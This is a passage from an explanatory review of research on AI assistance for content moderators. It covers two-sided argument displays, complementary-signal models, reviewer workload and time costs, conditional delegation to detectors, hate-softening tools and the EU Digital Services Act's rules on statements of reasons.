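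The advantage of the two-sided display depended on the kind of error and was largest for near misses, where the odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times as high. Sekwenz and colleagues write that the advantage was present for all three kinds, but the odds ratio for out-of-scope errors in their statistical model is about 0.8, which means no advantage. Most people can spot an out-of-scope error, such as labelling a post about driving out foreigners as forged data, without a counterargument.

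Subtle toxicity is closer to the near miss. An explanation that the bicycle post "gives neighbours security advice" is plausible and partly true, so a moderator has little reason to look further unless the screen also shows an argument against it.

Whether a two-sided display pays off overall depends on how often the advice is right. If a is that share, then according to these results:

Gain in accuracy from showing both sides = 0.28 × (1 − a) − 0.047 × a

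The gain from the two-sided display is zero when about 86% of the advice is right. The display loses 3 points if 95% is right and gains 8 if 60% is right. In a queue like the one in Bachar and colleagues' routing experiment, where only about a third of the verdicts were right, it would gain 17 points. These figures are based on the assumptions that moderators would react as the participants did and that a third of the errors would be of each kind. In practice, a good detector probably makes few out-of-scope errors, which would favour the two-sided display.

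#### What the comparison leaves open

Sekwenz and colleagues do not report how often the group without help chose the right provision, so the 74% is hard to interpret. If that group was right 60% of the time, the arguments helped even when they leaned the wrong way. If it was right 85% of the time, the two-sided display misled some readers, though fewer than the single recommendation did. If it was right about 74% of the time, participants may have ignored the arguments.

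Only the display with a single reason had an answer already highlighted on the form, and people often leave such answers unchanged. Part of the 28-point difference may therefore come from the highlighting, which a platform could remove without writing any counterarguments. Separating the effect of the highlighting from that of the arguments would require a group that saw the single reason with nothing highlighted.

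Neither display clearly changed how well people justified their reports. Two trained coders rated the written reasons from 1 to 5 for coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, depth and overall quality. None of these ratings differed reliably between the three groups. Unaided reporters scored 0.05 to 0.15 points lower on every measure than those shown a single recommendation, a gap that could be chance. These results don't support the abstract's claim that a single recommendation can make reasons worse than unaided reporting.

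The form made everyone mark the elements of the offence and quote evidence, which may have hidden a benefit. But the result fits a simpler explanation, that arguments against a provision lead people to pick a different one without understanding the law any better. A moderator who has to explain a removal to the post's author would need to understand the rule behind it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about wrongly blocked speech. The researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts, so if a display encouraged false reports, some of the evidence would have been removed. They measured "over-removal" in the trials with overbreadth errors, where 92% of the two-sided group and 82% of the other group asked for a severe action such as deleting the post. That difference was not significant, and every post in those trials was illegal, so deletion may well have been appropriate.

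Professional moderators would know more than the participants and have less time. Participants took more than three minutes per report, compared with an average of about 18 seconds per post in the Snapchat study. The illegal posts showed banned symbols, called for crimes, attacked foreigners or offered drugs for sale, so the experiment didn't test whether people notice an implied insult. The result is good evidence that people accept fewer wrong suggestions when they see competing arguments and no highlighted answer, but the study didn't test whether that holds for quick decisions about subtle posts.

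### Naming only what an earlier judgement missed

Two-sided arguments may repeat much that the moderator already knows. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a language model to leave that out. The method starts from an existing judgement, which could be a detector's verdict, another reviewer's decision or the moderator's own first impression. The model then looks for features of the text, called complementary signals, that would improve the decision of someone who already has that judgement.

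#### A useful feature can be redundant

Suppose a first reviewer has judged 100 posts. She called 40 of them toxic and was right about 32. She called the other 60 harmless and was right about 48. A moderator who copied all her verdicts would be right on 80 posts.

Now suppose software can point out either of two features:

| Feature | Posts with it | Toxic among them | First reviewer's verdict on them | Right decisions using her verdict and the feature |
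|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a slur | 30 | 27 | Toxic | 80 |
| Ties a warning about crime to someone's origin | 12 | 9 | Harmless | 86 |

The slur is the better sign of toxicity, since 90% of posts with one are toxic, compared with 75% of posts with the warning. But the first reviewer had already caught every post with a slur, so pointing out the slur changes no decision. The warning appears in 12 posts, all of which she approved. A moderator who reverses those verdicts corrects 9 mistakes and makes 3 new ones.

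This is how Guo and colleagues define the value of a feature:

Value = accuracy of the best decisions from judgement and feature − accuracy of the best decisions from judgement alone

In the example, the slur has a value of 0 and the warning a value of 0.06.

#### How the model learns which features to name

Training requires a set of texts for which both the existing judgement and the correct answer are known. It then runs in five steps:

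1. A language model lists the relevant features it finds in each text. The researchers keep those that occur often enough to measure.
2. The model goes through the texts again and marks which features each one contains.
3. A statistical model estimates how likely each answer is, given the existing judgement and the features.
4. For each text, the software picks the smallest set of features that most improves on the existing judgement. If nothing improves on it, the correct output is an empty list.
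5. The researchers train the language model to produce these lists, first from examples and then by trial and error. It earns a reward in proportion to the improvement, and nothing for naming a feature that the text doesn't contain.

The language model was Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. For content moderation, the researchers used DICES, a dataset of about 1,300 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Many annotators had judged each conversation. The existing judgement came from the largest demographic group of annotators, millennial Asian women with a college degree. The researchers treated the majority vote of all annotators as the correct answer.

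The group's label matched the majority 84.7% of the time. With the four useful features that the trained model found, the best possible decisions would match the majority 87.8% of the time. Most of that gain came from one feature, whether the chatbot's reply promoted or condoned violence. Without the training, the same language model found no features that improved on the label.

### The experiment with complementary signals

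Guo and colleagues then tested the signals in a preregistered study of 232 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each person judged whether the last chatbot reply in 28 conversations was toxic, seven with each of four displays. Every display included the conversation and the demographic group's label. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

| Additional help | Participants right |
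|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Complementary signals | 60.9% |
| Features chosen without regard to the group's label | about 48% |
| Another model's prediction, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% |

The figure for the third display comes from the published odds ratios. The signals raised accuracy by 11 points compared with no help, and the researchers' analysis leaves almost no doubt that the gain is real for these conversations. The order of the displays made no noticeable difference, so practice and tiredness don't explain the gain.

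People benefited to very different degrees. In the statistical model, the standard deviation of the gain between people is about as large as the average gain. If individual gains follow the bell curve the model assumes, roughly one person in six got no benefit from the signals or did worse with them.

#### Unaided accuracy at the level of a coin toss

The 49.8% is hard to explain. Random guessing would have given 50%, and participants saw a label that was correct 84.7% of the time across the dataset. Someone who copied the label each time without reading the conversations should have done better than participants did with any of the four displays, including the one with complementary signals.

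One possible explanation is that the conversations were not typical. Guo and colleagues describe how they were chosen differently in the main text and the appendix. According to the appendix, the software drew them at random from the dataset for each participant, in which case the label should have been right about 85% of the time. If the conversations instead included many that the group had labelled wrongly, people who trusted the label would have done badly. The 11-point gain would then apply to an unusually difficult selection, and the gain across an ordinary queue would be smaller.

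It's also possible that participants paid little attention to the label and had different ideas about toxicity. The correct answer was a majority opinion with no written policy behind it, so a participant could read a conversation carefully, reach a defensible view and still be counted as wrong. In one example shown in the interface, the chatbot claims that people can recognise neo-Nazis by "their looks and their behavior", and reasonable people could disagree about whether that reply is toxic.

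#### Did people follow the reason or a hidden verdict?

Unlike BiasX, this experiment tested a verdict without a reason, which did not help. At face value, that is evidence that naming a feature helps in a way that a verdict alone does not.

The comparison is fair only if the predictions were as accurate as the signals on the conversations that participants saw. The two were about equally accurate across the whole dataset. If that was also true of these conversations, participants must have disregarded most of the predictions. In Carton and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, crowdworkers who saw only a detector's verdict moved towards it.

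A complementary signal can also reveal a verdict. The model learns to show a signal only when it adds something to the label, so the appearance of one suggests that the label may be wrong. In the example of the 100 posts, a moderator could get all 6 additional decisions right without reading the posts, by reversing the first reviewer whenever the warning feature appeared. Participants in the experiment could have used a similar shortcut, particularly with a signal such as "promotes violence", which strongly suggests the answer.

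The comparison with ordinary features has a different weakness. The complementary signals came with an excerpt from the conversation and a sentence explaining the pattern. The other display named features such as explicit insults, and its description mentions neither. People may have done better with the complementary signals because they could see where the problem was, rather than because the model had chosen features that the label missed. To find out, the researchers would have to show both kinds of feature in the same format.

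### Where each design can fail

When moderators see arguments on both sides, they have to judge how strong each one is and compare them. Showing them only what they are missing gives them less to read, but they have to decide how much one additional fact should count against an existing judgement.

#### A weak argument in equal space

Some posts have only one reasonable interpretation. "Lock your bikes, three went missing last week" is ordinary advice, but a display that always shows arguments on both sides would have to include one for removal, perhaps that the post "hints at newcomers". A moderator who had never thought of that interpretation would then have to rule it out. For an openly hateful post such as "immigrants are parasites", the software would have to write a defence.

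The existing results give only limited cause for concern. If a weak defence made hateful tweets seem more acceptable, their average rating in the GPT-3 survey should have fallen when readers saw both arguments, but it did not. In the reporting experiment, the 4.7-point loss when the advice was right is consistent with weak alternatives misleading some people, but it may be due to chance. A larger sample of clear-cut posts would test this better.

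Software could also vary the strength of the arguments to match the evidence, as a fair summary would. But it would then have to estimate which side is stronger, and that estimate can be wrong, just as a detector's verdict can. The reporting experiment simulated this error by giving the wrong provision the better arguments. About a quarter of the people with the two-sided display still chose a wrong provision.

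#### An empty list that looks like approval

A complementary model may list nothing because it overlooked something, but a moderator may take the empty result as confirmation that the earlier judgement is right. Guo and colleagues also tried their method on chest X-ray reports and discussed the results with two doctors. One doctor noticed that the model had left out a patient's relevant history of heart problems. The doctor could notice this because the whole report was on view, whereas a moderator who reads only the model's output would miss such an omission.

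The method also drops rare features because it can't estimate their value reliably. On DICES, 11 candidates fell below the threshold, and adding them back would not have improved accuracy on average. But on a platform, a rare feature may be a new coded insult, and an average over old conversations can't show how much it will matter next month.

#### Values that go out of date

Whether a feature is complementary depends on the judgement it is meant to improve. Suppose the first reviewer in the earlier example learns to recognise warnings that single out people by origin, and starts to call those 12 posts toxic herself. Her verdicts alone are now right on 86 posts, and pointing out the feature adds nothing. Guo and colleagues expect this problem when one person makes both the first judgement and the final decision, because seeing the signals may teach that person what to look for. A signal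 can also be new to one moderator and obvious to a more experienced colleague, but the model in their experiment learned from the labels of a whole group.

A change in the posts can be worse, because following an outdated signal can add errors. Suppose a series of real thefts leads many people to post warnings, and only 5 of the 12 posts with the feature are now toxic. A moderator who leaves the first reviewer's approvals alone is right on 7 of the 12, while one who still reverses them whenever the signal appears is right on only 5.

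To keep the signals useful, a platform would need to keep collecting posts with both an early judgement and a reliable final answer. Appeals and second reviews could provide some of these, but appealed decisions aren't a random sample. The platform would then have to repeat the estimates and retrain the model. For each dataset, the researchers used several thousand labelled examples to work out which features were worth naming, then trained the model for about 30 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

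## Reading time, workload and the choice of which posts get an explanation

Training a model to find complementary signals takes data and computing time. Moderators also need time to read anything added to the display, and a few extra seconds per post add up to days of work over a long queue.

### The cost over 100,000 posts

In BiasX, crowdworkers with expert-written explanations took 4.3 seconds longer per post than people who saw only the post. At Snapchat, tags saved professional moderators 1.34 seconds. Over 100,000 reviewed posts, that would mean:

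| Display | Posts that get it | Change per post | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | All 100,000 | +4.3 s | +119 hours |
| Tags | All 100,000 | −1.34 s | −37 hours |
| Written explanation | The hardest 10,000 | +4.3 s | +12 hours |

The two studies tested different people on different posts, so the table shows the scale of the effect but is not a forecast. The 4.3 seconds is also a difference between medians. A few posts that take several minutes hardly change a median, but they would add to a real team's total. The last row assumes that explanations take no longer to read on hard posts than on easy ones.

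The expert explanations raised accuracy by 4.7 points, so the 119 hours would produce about 4,700 more correct decisions, or one for every minute and a half of extra time. On the hard posts, the gain was about 7.5 points, or one more correct decision per minute. GPT-3.5's explanations took just as long and brought no overall gain. Moderators working at the speed of the unaided BiasX participants could instead do about 40,000 second reviews in 119 hours. No known study has tested which use of the time prevents more errors.

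Calabrese and colleagues propose adding free text to the tags only for complex posts, which would combine the last two rows. If the two effects were additive, the team would still save about 25 hours.

### How scarce review time is

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much hate speech Twitter's moderators could have handled. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets sampled from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, before the company was sold and became X. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful, and about 80% of those were still online five months later.

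The researchers then simulated a queue in which a detector ranks the tweets and people review them from the top. The number of tweets that a team can finish in a day is:

Tweets finished = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

If each moderator reviewed 100 tweets per hour for eight hours a day, and each tweet needed three reviewers, the staffing that Twitter reported in 2023 would have prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. This estimate uses likes, replies and shares in a tweet's first ten minutes as a proxy for exposure. English, French and German users would have seen considerably less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have had almost no effective moderation.

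These assumptions about speed were deliberately cautious. Three reviewers per tweet is more than platforms normally use, and the staffing figures date from after large job cuts. More optimistically, the simulation counts every review of a hateful tweet as a correct and timely removal.

A pace of 100 tweets per hour leaves 36 seconds for each review. Adding the time differences from BiasX and Snapchat to that pace gives:

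| Set-up | Tweets finished per moderator per day |
|---|---|
| Three reviewers, no explanation | 267 |
| Three reviewers, written explanation | 238 |
| Three reviewers, tags | 277 |
| Two reviewers, no explanation | 400 |

Showing written explanations on every tweet would cut capacity by about a tenth. The number of reviewers per tweet affects capacity far more than the display does, so a platform could make up for this loss if explanations made one of the three reviewers unnecessary. However, the researchers assumed three because the annotators had agreed only moderately about what was hateful, so dropping one could lead to more wrong decisions.

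The simulated queue also contains few hateful tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, which implies that only about 1 tweet in 22 in that top group was hateful. If software wrote "this is hateful because..." beside each tweet in that group, it would be wrong about 95% of the time. Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets that used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model that gave verdicts without scores, found much of the hate but also had very low precision.

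Tonneau and colleagues argue that platforms could afford much more review. Paying moderators $20 an hour to prevent 80% of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. At the same wage, the 119 extra hours for written explanations would cost about $2,400. Money may therefore be less of an obstacle than the number of moderators a platform is willing to employ.

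### Showing fewer explanations

To spend less time on explanations, a platform can decide when to show one based on the detector's uncertainty, the moderator's first decision or the moderator's request.

#### Only when the detector is unsure

Explaining only uncertain cases should spare moderators from reading explanations of posts they would judge correctly anyway. In BiasX, even expert explanations made no clear difference on easy posts. If the detector is unsure about a tenth of the queue, reading the explanations takes the 12 hours shown in the first table.

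However, a detector may be confidently wrong on the subtle posts where moderators need help. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 posts imply an insult. The detector is unsure about 300, correctly flags 200 with confidence and confidently rates 500 as harmless. Explanations would appear on the 300 uncertain posts but not on the 500. Moderators would see those 500 only through user reports or spot checks, and might take the missing explanation as a sign that the post was harmless.

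False alarms with high confidence scores are also a problem. In the Twitter study, precision stayed low even among the highest-scoring tweets, partly because detectors misclassified tweets that quoted hate as tweets that expressed it.

Disagreement between several detectors could be a better trigger for showing an explanation than one detector's score. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Reddit that could provide this signal. One version has seven "experts", small language models each trained on moderators' decisions in a different community. For each new comment, the system weights the experts by how relevant they seem and adds up the weights of those that vote for removal. If the total is above 0.5, the system's decision is "remove".

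Suppose the three most relevant experts on the bicycle post have weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and only the last two vote for removal. Their weights add up to 0.55, so the verdict is "remove", although the most relevant expert disagrees. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then explains how the system reached its verdict, and the explanation could point out the split.

Goyal and colleagues checked by hand that the explanations matched the system's decision process, but this check did not test whether the explanations help moderators. The expert models could all miss the same insult because they started from the same base model. No known experiment in moderation has compared explaining selected posts with explaining all of them.

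#### After a first decision

A screen could hide the detector's explanation until the moderator has made a provisional decision. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting advice. It should keep a persuasive explanation from shaping the moderator's first reading of the post.

Results from other fields are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier research and reports that in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced automatic acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations have. But in an experiment with 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They were particularly ineffective for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the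 roles that people give language models in decisions, cites work in which cognitive forcing made overreliance worse.

False reasons also changed people's minds in the experiment by Danry and colleagues, although participants had rated each statement beforehand.

Moderators may also dislike the extra step, which they would have to repeat hundreds of times a day. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier findings that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

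To save time, a platform could show the reason only when the moderator's first decision contradicts the detector. If recording that decision takes one extra second per post, 100,000 posts take an extra 28 hours. If moderators contradict the detector on 20,000 of them and spend 4.3 seconds reading each reason, that adds another 24 hours. The total is 52 hours, compared with 119 if moderators read a reason for every post.

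But this version could push moderators towards removal. In a queue where the detector has flagged every post, the reason would appear only when a moderator wanted to approve one, so it could turn approvals into removals but never the reverse. A moderator who first decided to remove "Lock your bikes, three went missing last week" would agree with the detector and never see the reason. To avoid this, the system would also need to include prompts to reconsider some removals. No known study has tested delayed reasons with moderators.

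#### On request

If moderators have to click to see an explanation, they can skip it on posts they find easy. Most of Snapchat's moderators already used the rule text this way. In the trial with software engineers, collapsing the AI-written changes removed the slowdown.

A moderator who opens one explanation in ten would spend about the same 12 hours as if only the hardest tenth of posts came with explanations. But people ask for help only when they notice that they need it, and a hurried reader may not have any doubts about the bicycle post.

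The closest known test in moderation is the HateBuffer experiment by Park et al., in which one group could click on softened or hidden words to see the originals. Some participants opened nearly everything because they felt responsible for getting the decision right. One opened the offensive wording only twice, to avoid the stress of reading it. Because the clicks revealed part of the comment rather than a reason, the experiment doesn't measure how often moderators would open an explanation.

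### Deciding in advance where to trust the detector

People can decide beforehand which kinds of posts to trust the detector on, instead of checking its classification of every post. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this with 240 Mechanical Turk workers in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. Participants searched a collection of comments for a word, looked at how the detector had classified the results, and chose at least ten words as rules. If a comment contains a chosen word and the detector classifies it as toxic, the system reports it.

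An ordinary keyword filter reports every comment that contains a given word, while the delegation rule reports only those that the detector also labels toxic. Suppose a word appears in 1,000 comments, half of them toxic. The filter reports all 1,000 and is right 50% of the time. If the detector labels 450 of them toxic and is correct about 405, the delegation rule is right 90% of the time but misses 95 toxic comments.

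The researchers tested four displays on each of two collections of comments, with 30 people per group. In each collection, one group wrote ordinary filter rules without the detector. The second group saw the detector's verdicts, the third saw the verdicts with highlighted words, and the fourth saw both plus a list of the 15 words that most often influenced the detector. One collection had roughly 23,000 comments from Wikipedia, the source of the detector's training data. The other had 22,000 comments from Reddit, which the detector had not been trained on.

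| | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation rules against the detector alone | More precise | More precise |
| Delegation rules against ordinary filter rules | More precise | No advantage |

On Wikipedia, delegation worked even for harmless words. "You" made a good delegation rule because the detector could usually distinguish attacks that used the word from polite questions, though the word alone would make a very poor filter.

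On Reddit, the detector was too weak for the rules to compensate. Even when it reported only comments it scored above 0.93, just 58% of its reports were correct. Lai and colleagues had also tried a version of their model in a real Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false alarms.

Explanations helped people write rules faster but not better. Participants with the word list wrote the most rules per minute, often by copying words from the list. On Reddit, their rules had lower combined precision than those of people who saw only the verdicts or people who wrote ordinary filters. Many chose "fuck", a word on the list that Reddit users often write without attacking anyone.

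Studying the detector once appeals to a busy team because it replaces reading a reason on every post. Participants spent about ten minutes on their rules. But someone has to check the rules again whenever the detector or the community's language changes, and the experiment did not measure that work. The detector was a 2022 design, and no known study has repeated the experiment with a newer model.

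Keyword rules work poorly for subtle toxicity. No word in the bicycle post marks it as an insult, and a rule for "bicycles" would mostly match ordinary conversations. A platform could instead write rules in advance to identify posts on which it does *not* trust the detector, such as warnings about crime that mention someone's origin. Those posts could get an explanation or a second reviewer whatever their score. The platform would then not have to rely on the detector's scores to flag the posts it tends to get wrong, but Lai and colleagues did not test this approach.

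### Emotional load

Moderators' workload includes repeated exposure to insults as well as the time spent reading. HateBuffer hides the group that a comment targets and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. In a Korean example, "downfall" became "embarrassing moment". GPT-4o wrote the replacements, and the researchers picked those that best kept the meaning.

Park et al. split 80 people, eleven of whom had experience as moderators, into four equal groups and asked them to moderate 100 comments for an imaginary news site. Half of the comments were hateful. Participants rated the severity of each comment and chose whether to delete it.

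| Text shown | Severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Mood afterwards (−24 to 24) | Fatigue afterwards (−28 to 54) | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 1.95 | 9.05 | 62% | 4% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 2.70 | 6.20 | 54% | 4% | 18.1 |
| Offensive words softened | 3.66 | 0.20 | 8.35 | 67% | 7% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | −0.30 | 10.50 | 71% | 13% | 25.2 |

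The paper doesn't give the shares of harmless comments deleted, but readers can calculate them from its figures for accuracy and for hateful comments deleted. Rounding may put the results off by a percentage point or two.

All three altered versions made the comments seem less severe, but none protected people's mood or energy. Mood started at 10 to 12 points and fell sharply in every group, and the differences between groups afterwards were small enough to be due to chance. Park et al. suggest that softened text made people spend longer on each comment and imagine the original words, which may have cancelled out the benefit. They also note that a session of less than half an hour is much shorter than a moderator's working day.

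The full tool raised the share of hateful comments deleted from 62% to 71%, though this difference could also be chance. The share of harmless comments deleted also rose by 9 points, so accuracy stayed at 79%. Even if the difference is real, this suggests that people became more willing to delete comments, not better at telling hateful ones from harmless ones.

The full tool added about 4.3 seconds per comment, almost exactly as much as the explanations in BiasX. Over 100,000 comments, that would add 118 hours, with no measured improvement in well-being to justify the extra time.

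In interviews, participants who read altered text said that it gave them some distance, a benefit that the mood and fatigue scales may have missed. Some participants who read the original text worried about absorbing the opinions in it. After reading comment after comment attacking some baseball players, one began to wonder whether the players had really done something wrong.

Written explanations might instead expose moderators to more open insults than the posts contain. The bicycle post only hints that immigrants are thieves, but its explanation states this outright. HateBuffer did not test explanations, so it is unknown whether reading such sentences all day adds to the strain.

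### Reasons for the reviewer and reasons for the user

Platforms want explanations for their moderators, but they also have to give reasons to the people whose posts they remove. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that removes or restricts a post generally has to send the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to give the facts behind the decision, identify the law or platform rule that the post broke, and explain why the post counts as a violation. It also has to tell the author how to contest the decision and, where relevant, disclose the use of automated tools.

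Article 20 requires online platforms, apart from most small ones, to give users at least six months to challenge a decision free of charge. Qualified staff have to supervise the outcome of these complaints, and the platform can't leave it to software alone.

A reason that helps a reviewer think is different from one that justifies a decision to a user. For the bicycle post, they might read:

| Reader | Suitable text |
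|---|---|
| Reviewer, before the decision | "The only ground for the warning seems to be where the family comes from. Do earlier posts mention thefts?" |
| Author, after a removal | "We removed your post under rule H4 because it accuses a family of theft on the basis of their national origin." |

The reviewer's version leaves the question open and includes something to check. The author's version has to justify a decision, and including doubts would make it less clear.

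Using one text for both would save a lot of time. Suppose a team removes 10,000 posts. At a minute each, writing the statements takes 167 hours. If a model drafts them and moderators check each one in 15 seconds, the work takes 42 hours. But if moderators see the draft before they decide, they start with a finished argument for removal. Writing the statement could also act as a check, since a moderator who can't explain a removal may realise that there is no reason for it.

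A shared text can also misinform the post's author. Suppose the model's draft says that a post compares immigrants to thieves, but the moderator removes it because it reveals the family's address. If the draft goes out unchanged, the author will be given the wrong reason and may argue against it in the complaint. Article 17 requires the facts that the decision rests on, so a plausible reason that the moderator didn't use is not enough.

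One way to separate the two is to let the moderator decide first, then mark the rule and the words that break it. A model could write the statement from those choices. This would take longer than approving a finished draft, and no known study has tested it with moderators.

Complaints raise the same problem. A reviewer who reads the original statement first has a one-sided argument in mind before seeing the post. Reading the post and the author's complaint first would avoid this, although the reviewer would still need the statement to judge whether the decision was justified. The extra care is feasible because complaints are fewer than decisions. If authors contest 1,000 of 100,000 decisions, an additional minute on each complaint takes about 17 hours in total. Park et al. warn that if the moderator judged a softened version of the post, the author's complaint will be about words the moderator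 may never have seen.
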